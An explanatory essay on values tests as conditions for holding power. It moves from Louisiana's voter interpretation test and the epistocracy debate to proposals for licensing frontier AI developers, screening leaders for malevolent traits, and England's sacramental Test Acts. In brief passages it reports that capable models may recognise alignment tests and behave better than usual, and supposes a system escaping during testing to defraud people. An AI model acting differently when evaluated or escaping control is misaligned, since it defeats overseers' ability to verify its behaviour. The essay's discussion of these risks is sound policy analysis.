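# Tests of values as a condition of power: how they are captured, and what this means for deciding who may control advanced AI

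## What a values test is and how it can be captured

A values test makes holding power conditional on a person's or organisation's beliefs, intentions or character. Governments have used such tests, usually mixed with tests of knowledge, to decide who may vote, hold office or handle dangerous technology. Some people now want a similar test for whoever controls advanced AI.

In Louisiana in the 1950s and early 1960s, the voter registrar of a parish (the state's name for a county) could pick a section of the state or federal constitution, ask an applicant to explain it, and decide whether the explanation was good enough. One registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant. A Black applicant who was asked to explain a clause about a tax on railway cars restated it correctly, including the rate, and failed. Judge Wisdom set out both answers in *United States v. State of Louisiana*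 (1963), his opinion for a divided three-judge federal court that struck down the test. Accepting the gibberish was a false pass, meaning that the test admitted someone it should have stopped, and rejecting the correct answer was a false refusal, the opposite error.

### Knowledge, values and conduct

One provision of Louisiana's constitution tested voters on both knowledge and values. It required them to show understanding, but also to have "good character and reputation", to be attached to the principles of the state and federal constitutions, and to be well disposed towards the order and happiness of the state and the nation. Conduct rules differ from both kinds of test because they concern specified acts that other people can check, such as paying a tax or taking a bribe.

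An argument by Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, helps to separate the three. He imagines five murder trials, which Kogelmann (2022) retells in *Finding the Epistocrats*. One jury ignores the evidence, one reasons from wishful thinking or conspiracy theories, one cannot follow the case, one convicts because it dislikes people of the defendant's race or religion, and one has taken bribes. An examination could catch much of the ignorance, bad reasoning and incapacity, and a rule against bribes, backed by bank records, deals with the bribery. The prejudiced jury is harder to deal with, because its members may know the law and the evidence perfectly well and convict anyway.

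Kogelmann considers what an examiner could test. Factual knowledge is easy, because political scientists have survey questions on civics and current events, and schools have standard examinations in economics. Psychologists have tests of reasoning. Moral knowledge is harder, since the experts disagree about the answers, although an examiner could check whether a candidate reasons competently about moral theories and cases. An examination can't test motivation, because candidates asked whether they always try to act justly will all say yes, including those who don't. Gibbons (2022) found this convincing in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, which otherwise defends rule by the knowledgeable against one of its critics.

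People often judge one another's motives well from past behaviour. A formal test is different because it attaches a reward to looking good.

### The working parts of a test

A test that decides who may hold power has five working parts, and all five are visible in Louisiana.

1. A written standard fixes what counts as passing. Louisiana's was a "reasonable interpretation" of any section. Wisdom pointed out that the words "understand" and "interpretation" have no definite meaning in law, whereas "read" and "write" leave an official little to decide.
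2. A measurement turns the standard into a result for a particular person. Registrars mostly examined people orally, so few records existed against which anyone could check a decision.
3. An examiner, or gatekeeper, decides who passes. This was the parish registrar.
4. Someone appoints the examiner. In every parish but Orleans the local governing body chose the registrar, and a state board could dismiss registrars at will.
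5. People need some way to appeal a result or repeal the test. The state pointed to its district courts. Wisdom found that they offered no effective remedy.

A person who passes the test receives a credential, such as a licence, a security clearance, a certificate or, in this case, registration as a voter.

When the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1965, Justice Black wrote that this was "not a test, but a trap". The state had already admitted that its law gave registrars discretion and no objective standard for using it. A sound part of a test can partly make up for a weak one. If refused applicants could have taken the same answers to an impartial board, the vague standard would probably have done less harm. In Louisiana the standard, the examiner and the appeal all failed, and the people who controlled appointments did not want to fix them.

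### Selection capture, industry capture and drift

Selection capture occurs when those in power shape the test, or choose the examiners, so that their own supporters pass. The term comes from the philosopher Adam Gibbons's *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, which applies it to voter examinations. For example, a ruling party could use surveys to learn which facts its own voters tend to know, then fill the examination with those facts. Gibbons quotes the law professor Ilya Somin on how a government can manipulate the choice of questions, the weight of each and the pass mark.

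In that example the party skews the result through the test's content, even though everyone sits the same paper and the markers are honest. A party can also leave the content unchanged and skew the result through administration, by deciding who has to sit the test, who gets the hard questions and how generously the examiner marks. Wisdom's court found both methods in Louisiana and held the test unconstitutional "as written and as administered".

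The two routes seem to call for different remedies, and the judges in Louisiana disagreed about which remedy to order. Judge West, in dissent, argued that if registrars had abused a lawful test, the court should forbid the abuse in the twenty-one parishes where the government had proved it and leave the test standing. The majority replied that no such order could cure a test whose wording gave registrars unlimited discretion. The majority had the better argument, because a court that orders a registrar to apply "reasonable interpretation" fairly has almost no standard for judging the registrar's next decision. A vague test is easy to capture through its administration, and the capture is hard to prove in any single case.

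In industry capture, by contrast, those who are supposed to be regulated get the regulator to serve their interests. Established hairdressers might persuade a licensing board to double the training that newcomers need, which would reduce competition without making haircuts safer. Gibbons, who calls this interest group capture and cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, explains it by the effort it takes to stay informed. Ordinary citizens gain very little from following the details of a regulation, but the affected industry gains a great deal, so it watches legislators closely and can reward or punish them.

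Gibbons notes that a test of voters' knowledge could in principle weaken industry capture, because a better-informed electorate might watch legislators more closely. But this would work only if the government had not already rigged the test to favour its friends. The two kinds of capture can also merge when the applicants are powerful enough to influence who examines them, as a large AI company might be.

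A credential drifts when it comes to track something other than its stated purpose, whether or not anyone intended it. Kogelmann gives the example of a society in which most volunteers are people of good will. The state therefore gives the vote to anyone who passes a knowledge examination and volunteers enough hours each month. People who want to vote start volunteering, and by the next election the hours no longer distinguish people of good will from everyone else, although nobody has lied or broken a rule. Kogelmann thinks the same would happen to any measurable sign of good character once power depended on it.

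One objection is that a single vote is worth too little for anyone to spend their weekends earning it. Kogelmann answers that people vote largely to express support for a side, much as sports fans do, and that fans go to considerable trouble for their team. This is plausible for some voters but less so for most. The answer is hardly needed for control of an advanced AI system, which is worth vastly more than one vote and would give applicants much stronger reasons to acquire whatever sign of virtue the examiners reward. Keeping the criteria secret would slow this, but Kogelmann finds it deeply objectionable to deny citizens a vote on grounds they cannot know. Secrecy would also undermine appeals, because refused applicants could not contest a standard they had never seen.

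### The debate over rule by the competent

The idea that power should go to those fit to use it is very old. Plato argued in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule, and compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none has studied navigation. He wanted the city to test future rulers from childhood for character as well as learning, by exposing them to fear and pleasure and watching who still acted in the city's interest. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill made the much milder proposal of a wide suffrage with extra votes for the better educated.

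Brennan is today's best-known advocate of giving more political power to those who know more, a system he calls epistocracy. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he wrote that democracy's trouble comes from incentives, not stupidity or bad schools. If a philanthropist offered you $10 million for passing an introductory economics course, you would probably learn some economics. If the offer were a one in 100 million chance of $10 million, you would stay ignorant. A single vote is like the second offer, so most voters sensibly don't bother to learn, and politicians then court uninformed voters.

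Brennan's moral argument is that voting is an exercise of power over other people. A defendant has a right not to face an ignorant or malicious jury, and Brennan holds that citizens have the same right against an ignorant or malicious electorate, whose decisions also bind people who never agreed to them. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, illustrate the underlying principle with a different comparison. People accept that airline pilots must pass exams but don't ask the same of water skiers, because an incompetent pilot endangers others while an incompetent skier mostly endangers himself. The argument is serious and gets stronger as the power in question grows. Anyone who accepts it for pilots needs a reason not to apply it to people whose decisions affect millions.

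Modern proposals are also much more modest than Plato's. The National Interest's *Against Democracy*, a defence of epistocracy, rejects philosopher-kings and argues that any reasonable version would spread power widely and keep the usual checks and balances. One version Brennan describes limits the vote to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, and another gives those people extra votes. A third draws 10,000 citizens by lot and lets them vote after they complete some training.

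Two of the standard objections, which Landa and Pevnick call the disagreement objection and the demographic objection, assume that everyone involved acts in good faith. The first is that reasonable people disagree about who is fit to govern, even though they agree about who can fly an aircraft, so any criterion will seem insulting to some citizens. The second is that the people who pass may share a background that biases them. Brennan accepts the facts behind the second objection. He expects that even if he designed the exam himself, those who passed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. He would prefer to let everyone vote, test everyone's knowledge, and have statisticians estimate what the same population would want if it were better informed. That removes the skew between groups, but someone still has to write the test. Landa and Pevnick instead argue that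 well-designed elections can already bring unusually competent people into office without an official list of who is competent.

Other critics doubt that a government would write the test in good faith, which is among the most common complaints against epistocracy. Somin's version is useful because he does not object to voter tests in principle. In *Can We Help Save Democracy by Requiring Voters to Pass a Test*, a post for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he observed that democracies already bar children from voting and require immigrants to pass civics tests that many natives would fail. But he argued that whichever party holds office would be tempted to write a test that its opponents' voters fail, and he asked whether readers of the left-leaning *Guardian* would trust a Conservative government to write it, or Conservatives a Labour one. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*,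 added that we may lack the knowledge to make such a system work well even if we wanted to. He is more favorable to the economist Bryan Caplan's scheme, which pays people for scoring well and takes the vote from nobody, presumably because a government gains less by rigging a cash prize than by rigging the electorate. Gibbons thinks the critics exaggerate how easy capture would be.

Brennan concedes that any epistocracy would suffer abuse. He expects it to work better in New Zealand or Denmark than in Russia or Venezuela, where whoever designed the requirements would be more likely to rig them. But he argues that democracy is also open to abuse, so the fair comparison is between two flawed systems. He also offers two safeguards. The state could use a widely accepted exam that already exists, such as the American citizenship test, or it could let voters choose the exam democratically. He reasons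 that people who cannot judge trade policy may still know what makes a good voter.

Both safeguards are reasonable for a test of facts, though a government whose majority depended on the citizenship test would soon try to influence the questions. They work badly for a test of values. There is no widely accepted test of good intentions to borrow, so someone would have to write one. And if voters chose its content, they would be choosing whose values disqualify a person from power, which is much of what they already fight about in elections.

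## Proposals to certify who may control advanced AI

Most proposals for certifying the people and organisations behind advanced AI are based on what a developer does, even when they use words like "responsible" and "trustworthy". They rely on safety tests, security measures and incident reports, which outsiders can check. Two depend far more on values. One would screen powerful people for malevolent traits, and the other is OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival whose values are good enough.

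### Government licences

Proposals to license frontier developers, the companies and public bodies that train the most capable AI models, became prominent in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to take licences away. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards and compulsory reporting for such models, and discussed licensing as a further step.

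Governments began by having AI developers report to them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected governments to later require permission for training runs. Developers would first have to send regulators a structured argument that a planned run was safe enough. Eventually they would need approval before starting it, as companies already do for rocket launches. Governments could enforce this by letting only compliant developers accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips that such training needs.

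Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, set out the legal form that permission could take in the United States. Developers would have to demonstrate safety before training a model, selling access to it or publishing its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The proposal draws on three American regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from laboratory studies through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. Mark and Scher expect American courts to accept a similar system for AI if Congress creates it by law, and they see slow rule-making as the larger obstacle. All three regulators mostly assess a product or plant and spend little time on its owner's intentions.

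Several bills in Congress would create some version of this certification. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers using more than a set amount of computing power submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

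The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because a developer would need approval for each advanced model before releasing it. This would write into law roughly what the US government already does by request. For example, the Center for American Progress describes how the government asked OpenAI to begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

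Under the July 2026 text, a new under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license those verifiers and write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The Secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model, even one it used only in-house, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One member of the president's cabinet would therefore have had authority, directly or through an appointee, over the safety requirements, the licensing of verifiers and the suspension of models. Trahan has since revised the bill.

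A more drastic proposal would license the developer itself. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as a permit system. A company that wanted to work on "advanced" AI would have to open its data centres and computer systems to the department's secretary, who would decide what counts as advanced and could change that definition over time. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

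These are conduct rules, but their scope is very easy to change. A secretary who can change the definition of "advanced" AI can choose which companies need a permit, much as Louisiana's registrars could choose which applicants faced the hard questions. A threshold in the statute would leave less room for favouritism but would go out of date faster.

### Private certifiers

Developers might seek certification voluntarily if it benefited them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests offering them protection from lawsuits over what users do with a model. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, but AI developers have no such assurance. Ball worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge will end up setting safety standards by deciding unusual cases one at a time.

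Under his scheme, a government commission licenses several private certifiers, choosing those with technical and legal credibility and independence from the industry. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits the developers it certifies every year. Victims of misuse can't sue a certified developer unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer remains liable for its own use of a model, for example if a system escapes during testing and defrauds people.

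If certifiers compete, developers may flock to the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is collective punishment. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax certifier, and B's model causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. The threat would work less well if one certifier covered most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to remove every leading developer's protection at once.

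Under Ball's proposal, the statute would also allow the commission to consider only whether an applicant can do the technical work of certification. This is a sensible defence against selection capture, since a government could not openly reject a certifier for its politics. Industry capture is harder to prevent, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. The scheme draws heavily on an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and Ball notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers the scheme would cover.

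The certificate would apply to a company rather than to a model, because models change almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon becomes obsolete. A certifier could therefore look at a developer's research practices, internal processes and general approach to safety. Most of that is conduct, but judging a company's general approach gives the certifier more discretion to reward firms whose culture it likes.

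In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate for AI systems already in use, which would carry no legal privilege. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that others can verify. Buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that copies its language, so careful developers gain little from their care. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

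The certificate would have several tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many developers already collect, and the higher ones would require increasingly strong evidence that a system benefits people. The scheme would be voluntary, but buyers could make it nearly compulsory by demanding it from suppliers, as large customers did with SOC 2, an audit standard for how companies protect customer data. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that the industry could capture the certifiers. As safeguards, they propose public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results.

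This scheme requires value judgments about what counts as a "benefit". A tutoring system might raise test scores but make children less willing to work alone, and people will disagree about whether that is an improvement. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define benefit. The examiner would still judge effects in the world, which are easier to argue about with evidence than the developer's intentions.

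### One permitted project

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes allowing only one institution in the world to build the most capable AI. Miotti (2025) calls it the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in *Taking control*, and first proposed it for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work.

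Who may train a model would depend on how much computing power the training uses. Above an upper threshold, only MAGIC could train models. Between that and a lower danger threshold, companies could do so if they showed that their systems were safe and were supervised by MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. Below the lower threshold, nothing would change. Miotti suggests an upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times that amount, so the limit would be well below what today's most advanced models use.

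Miotti does not trust companies to police themselves, because their voluntary safety policies let each company decide how much risk is acceptable and even break its own rules when it thinks a competitor is more dangerous. MAGIC's staff would need clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. But the plan includes no outside examiner for MAGIC. Its researchers and world leaders would decide when they had enough evidence to build more powerful systems. MAGIC would qualify because of the governments backing it, and nobody else would have a comparable system with which to resist a bad decision.

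Belfield explores a similar project, which the United States would run with its allies and private companies. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology firms. An international agency would also certify how well each country regulates frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Both countries and companies would then have a strong interest in who sat on the agency's board.

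### OpenAI's promise to a value-aligned rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared a race to build AGI that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

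OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. This promise is close to a pure values test. OpenAI would have decided whether a rival passed, and it had a strong commercial reason to fail every one. The Charter did not define good values, left the details to case-by-case agreements, and gave a rejected rival nobody to appeal to. OpenAI would also have made the forecast that triggered the promise.

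Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, which is an argument against looking for a worthy holder at all.

### Screening leaders for malevolent traits

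Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the most detailed proposal for judging character. They want better character tests for heads of government, chief executives and others whose decisions could shape the long-term future, including anyone whose feedback trains a very powerful AI system.

Althaus and Baumann focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little concern for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann worry about the extremes, such as a person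 who would kill former friends to secure power.

Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They admit that this evidence is limited, because historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and because political instability or extremist ideology may explain more than personality does. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders raise risks such as war and extremism. Still, a sadist would very likely use unchecked power differently from a decent person.

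Most existing tests are interviews or self-report questionnaires, so an intelligent, malevolent candidate can lie. Clinical diagnosis doesn't solve this, because doctors usually diagnose people who have committed crimes or whose lives have gone badly wrong. Researchers have therefore learned about psychopathy largely from prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths who were never caught. One of the most common measures, a 20-item checklist, illustrates the problem. Half of it covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the rest covers impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that a person with only the first group of traits is probably more dangerous than someone with both, because self-control helps a person rise and escape notice.

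They consider several ways to make lying harder:

- Former colleagues and friends could rate the candidate, although a skilled manipulator may have charmed, bribed or frightened them.
- Investigators could search the candidate's past for cruelty or dishonesty.
- Psychologists could set tasks that reveal personality without telling the candidate what they measure. The few existing tests of this kind seem to have low validity.
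- Brain scans could look for pleasure, or an absence of distress, when the candidate sees others in pain. This would need substantial scientific progress, and researchers would have to train the method on diagnosed psychopaths, who are probably unlike the candidates it is meant to catch.

Althaus and Baumann compare the result to a security clearance. Before someone gets access to top-secret material, investigators may interview their former spouses, friends and neighbours, read their medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. Few people would accept this for an ordinary job, but many accept it when the stakes are high enough. A trusted test could also turn private suspicion into public knowledge. Many people suspected Stalin, but an accuser without objective evidence sounded like a slanderer and risked reprisals.

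Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might use such a test to falsely brand political opponents as psychopaths. They also note that people tend to see malice in their opponents and overlook it on their own side. The test would need public trust to be useful, but the more people trusted it, the more harm a false result would do. A brain scan would be especially hard to contest, since few defendants could find an independent expert with the equipment to repeat it.

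Even an honestly run test would make many mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent, and the test catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. About 59 people fail, and roughly five in six of them are not highly malevolent. An employer with plenty of good candidates could accept that many wrongful rejections if the results stayed private. Publicly labelling those people as dangerous would be much harder to justify.

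Later proposals extend the screening to civil servants and staff at AI companies. Employers could use it at hiring, before promotion or during reviews, and could treat a bad result as disqualifying or as one piece of evidence. Some critics doubt that the Dark Tetrad is the right list of traits to screen for. A leader could score low on all four and still be spiteful, unforgiving or too proud to back down, which might be just as dangerous in a race between AI projects.

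Measurement remains the main obstacle. Tests that are harder to fake tend to be much noisier, so an ordinary questionnaire may predict a person's behaviour better even though some people lie on it. Intrusive methods, such as collecting everything a candidate has written online, might help, but they raise privacy problems. Easily faked questionnaires are still useful in anonymous research, where nobody gains by lying, but that is little help in choosing who controls an AI system.

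### How far each proposal judges values

The table runs roughly from conduct to values.

| Proposal | Who or what is certified | Who decides | What a pass permits | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A model | Commerce Department | Release | Safety evaluations |
| Licensed private certifiers | A developer | Private bodies under a public commission | Protection from some lawsuits | Published safety and security standards |
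| Ban Superintelligence Act | A developer | Secretary of a new department | Work on "advanced" AI | Access and compliance, with a movable threshold |
| Certificate for trustworthy AI | A system in use | Independent certifier | An advantage with buyers | Risks, plus evidence of benefit |
| International consortium | One institution | Member governments | Training above a global limit | Which governments run it, plus clearances for staff |
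| OpenAI's 2018 promise | A rival project | OpenAI | OpenAI's help | Values and attitude to safety |
| Malevolence screening | A person | Unsettled | A powerful position | Character |

The licences and certificates near the top are mostly rules of conduct, although people often call them tests of responsibility. A developer with selfish motives could meet all of them by securing its computers, running the required evaluations and reporting accidents honestly. They are therefore less ambitious than a test of virtue, but much easier to check.

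Safety evaluations can still have one weakness of a values test. A model may recognise that it is being tested for alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) and behave better than usual. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe this as a growing problem with capable models. A check on whether a company has encrypted its model weights avoids this problem.

### The case for certification

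A person who gains enough power through AI might never have to give it up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole control of superintelligence could achieve a "strategic monopoly" on power and leave its rivals at its mercy. AI surveillance might also keep a totalitarian regime in place indefinitely. They propose deterrence and limits on access rather than certifying people's character, but the danger they describe is a strong reason to check people before they gain such power.

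Most safeguards against bad rulers work after the rulers have taken power. Voters remove them, courts convict them, and soldiers and officials refuse their orders. Research on AI-enabled coups describes how a small group could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. If these safeguards might fail, a society has good reason to be stricter about who gets power in the first place.

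Leaving the technology open to everyone poses a different danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that terrorists could use AI to design biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. A company can block a user who asks it for such help, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. He still judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but warned that this could change. Limiting access to dangerous models usually does not require judging anyone's values, but someone must still decide who gets access for legitimate work on vaccines or cyber defence.

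Without certification, competition would still determine who controls advanced AI, and the rich and the ruthless would be most likely to win. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and that another jump of that size by 2030 would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university, start-up or volunteer group could afford that. Only a handful of very large companies and states could compete, and nobody would have chosen them for their judgement or concern for others.

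Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because they want power more and have fewer scruples about how they get it. They point out that choosing leaders by lottery would at least make malevolent people no more common among rulers than in the population. If so, even a mediocre screening test might improve on open competition, provided that ruthless people did not control the test.

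Conduct rules can't fully replace a judgement of character when deciding who may control advanced AI. A would-be dictator could follow every safety rule for years, build a reliable and obedient AI system, and then use it to seize power. Their first serious offence might leave no one able to punish them. A values test is meant to identify such a person beforehand, which is the best argument for attempting one even though intentions are hard to measure.

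### Would most people rule well?

Some writers on AI alignment think the character of whoever controls superintelligence matters less than this case assumes. They argue that rulers have done most of their harm out of fear, greed and ignorance rather than cruelty. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, and dictators caused enormous famines through mismanagement and because frightened officials sent them false reports. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need anyone's labour, would have no rivals to fear and would get accurate advice. Making everyone else rich would cost almost nothing, and an ordinarily decent person might become more generous over decades of safety and reflection. These writers therefore worry more about many competing people having powerful AI, because any one of them might be vicious enough to use it destructively.

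Much of this is plausible, but nobody has ever held such power, so there is little evidence for it. The argument also applies only after someone has won the struggle for power, and they would have to win it under the same pressures that made earlier rulers brutal. The ruler would then have to ask for honest advice and listen to it, and might prefer flattery.

If the optimists are right, a certifying body would have little reason to search for unusually wise or generous people, but it would still have reason to look for sadists. One optimistic estimate puts the chance of a truly horrible person among the likeliest controllers at between 1% and 10%, and even on this optimistic view, safety and good advice might never improve such a person. The body would then need only the narrow screen that Althaus and Baumann want, which is also the one that a clever and malevolent candidate would try hardest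 to fool.

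## Why oaths and tests of virtue measure the wrong thing

Nobody can observe another person's values directly, so an examiner has to look for a sign of them, such as an oath, a religious rite or a low score on a questionnaire about malevolent traits. A sign works well when people who lack the values find it hard to produce. Fluent French is good evidence that someone has learned French, because there is no easier way to become fluent. An oath of loyalty is a poor sign because a liar can swear it easily, while an honest person who objects to one clause has to choose between the office and their conscience. The people who want power most will also try hardest to produce whatever sign the examiner wants.

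England relied on signs of this kind from 1661 to 1828, when Parliament abolished the main one. The record is long enough to show who passed, who stayed out and why sensible people defended the system.

### England's sacramental test

Parliament passed the Corporation Act in 1661, a year after the monarchy was restored following the civil wars and republic. Corporations governed the towns, and many had a large say in choosing members of parliament. According to its preamble (British History Online, *An Act for the well Governing and Regulating of Corporations*), the Act aimed to keep the corporations in the hands of "persons well affected to His Majesty and the established Government".

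The king's commissioners had until March 1663 to purge the existing officials. Every mayor, alderman and town clerk had to swear allegiance and declare that it was never lawful to take up arms against the king. They also had to renounce the Solemn League and Covenant, a wartime pact to reform the church on Presbyterian lines. Anyone who refused lost his office as if he were "naturally dead". Parliament evidently doubted that oaths alone would expose its enemies, because it also let the commissioners dismiss a man who had met all these requirements if they thought this "expedient for the publique safety".

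After the purge, anyone elected to a corporation also had to have taken communion in the Church of England within the previous year. The purpose of this clause is disputed. The Oxford thesis *A Free and Protestant People* places the Act among the laws directed against Puritans. Lord Holland, who moved the repeal bill in the House of Lords in 1828, thought the clause could not have been aimed at Protestants. In his speech, recorded in Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates, he pointed out that Presbyterians still held most parishes in 1661 and that Parliament had not yet settled the Church's rites. He guessed that the clause's sponsors secretly wanted to keep out Catholics, but admitted that this was conjecture.

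The Test Act of 1673 had a clearer target. The official statute database lists it as the *Popish Recusants Act 1672*, and its purpose, according to its full title, was to prevent "Dangers which may happen from Popish Recusants", meaning Catholics who refused to attend Anglican services. Many people suspected King Charles II of Catholic sympathies, and his brother James, the heir to the throne, had become a Catholic. Holland recounted that Parliament withheld the king's money until he agreed to the Act.

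The Test Act of 1673 covered most civil and military offices under the Crown. Within three months, a new officeholder had to take communion in a parish church on a Sunday and get a certificate signed by the minister and a churchwarden. He then took it to court, where two witnesses swore that it was true. He also swore allegiance and signed a denial of transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. The courts displayed the names of those who had sworn, and anyone could read them for free. A man who kept his office without qualifying faced a £500 fine and could no longer bring a lawsuit, receive a legacy or act as a child's guardian. *1673 Test Act* reproduces a diary entry in which John Evelyn recorded taking communion that April "upon obligation of the late Act of Parliament" and presenting his proof in Chancery.

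This was a far better form of record-keeping than Louisiana's oral examinations. The procedure was public, witnesses confirmed the result, and local officials had little discretion. It established very reliably that a man had taken communion on a particular Sunday, but it could not establish whether he was loyal.

The Act did catch some of the people Parliament feared. James gave up his post as head of the navy in 1673 rather than comply, which revealed his religion to the country. So the test worked on a Catholic who refused to pretend. But it did not apply to the throne. James became king in 1685 and used his royal powers to suspend the tests, which came back into force only when he lost power, as Stevens (2019) describes in *Public Office*.

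### Who passed and who stayed out

Dissenters, the Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, soon found that they could meet the letter of both Acts. Ramsbottom's *Presbyterians and 'Partial Conformity' in the Restoration Church of England* reports that some office-seekers took Anglican communion as seldom as once a year, collected their certificate and otherwise attended their own meetings. Contemporaries called this occasional conformity. The Tories, the conservatives in Parliament, tried to ban it between 1702 and 1704 and succeeded in 1711, but Parliament repealed the ban within the decade. Holland told the Lords that the two Acts had been properly in force for seven years at most.

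Many occasional conformists were sincere. Richard Baxter, a leading Puritan minister, taught that Christians should sometimes take communion with the established church even if they disliked its rites, because he considered schism a sin. His followers could take the sacrament with a clear conscience and would have done so without any law. Other Dissenters thought the practice hypocritical. According to an EBSCO reference article, it was more common among Presbyterians and Congregationalists than among Baptists and Quakers. The test therefore separated Dissenters by their beliefs about communion, which had little to do with how dangerous they were. Presbyterians had helped lead the war against Charles I, whereas most Quakers refused to fight.

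Cynical people could pass these tests too. Oliver Ellsworth, a Connecticut politician, made this point in a December 1787 newspaper essay defending the new American constitution's ban on religious tests for office, reprinted as CSAC's *A Landholder VII* (2024). He wrote that England's "most abandoned characters" took the sacrament to qualify for public employment, and that the law obliged the clergy to give it to them. Many of those clergy, he added, had signed the Church's thirty-nine articles of belief while rejecting several of them. He argued that men of loose principles would always evade such laws by "an external compliance", and that if the laws excluded anyone, it would be honest men.

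Some members of the British establishment came to agree. William Sturges Bourne, who wanted to protect the Church with a different declaration, told the Commons in 1828 that the test might keep out conscientious men but could never restrain "men of a contrary disposition". He was also sorry to hear that people went to one London church at set times to take communion to qualify for office, according to Hansard's *Corporation and Test Acts Repeal Bill*.

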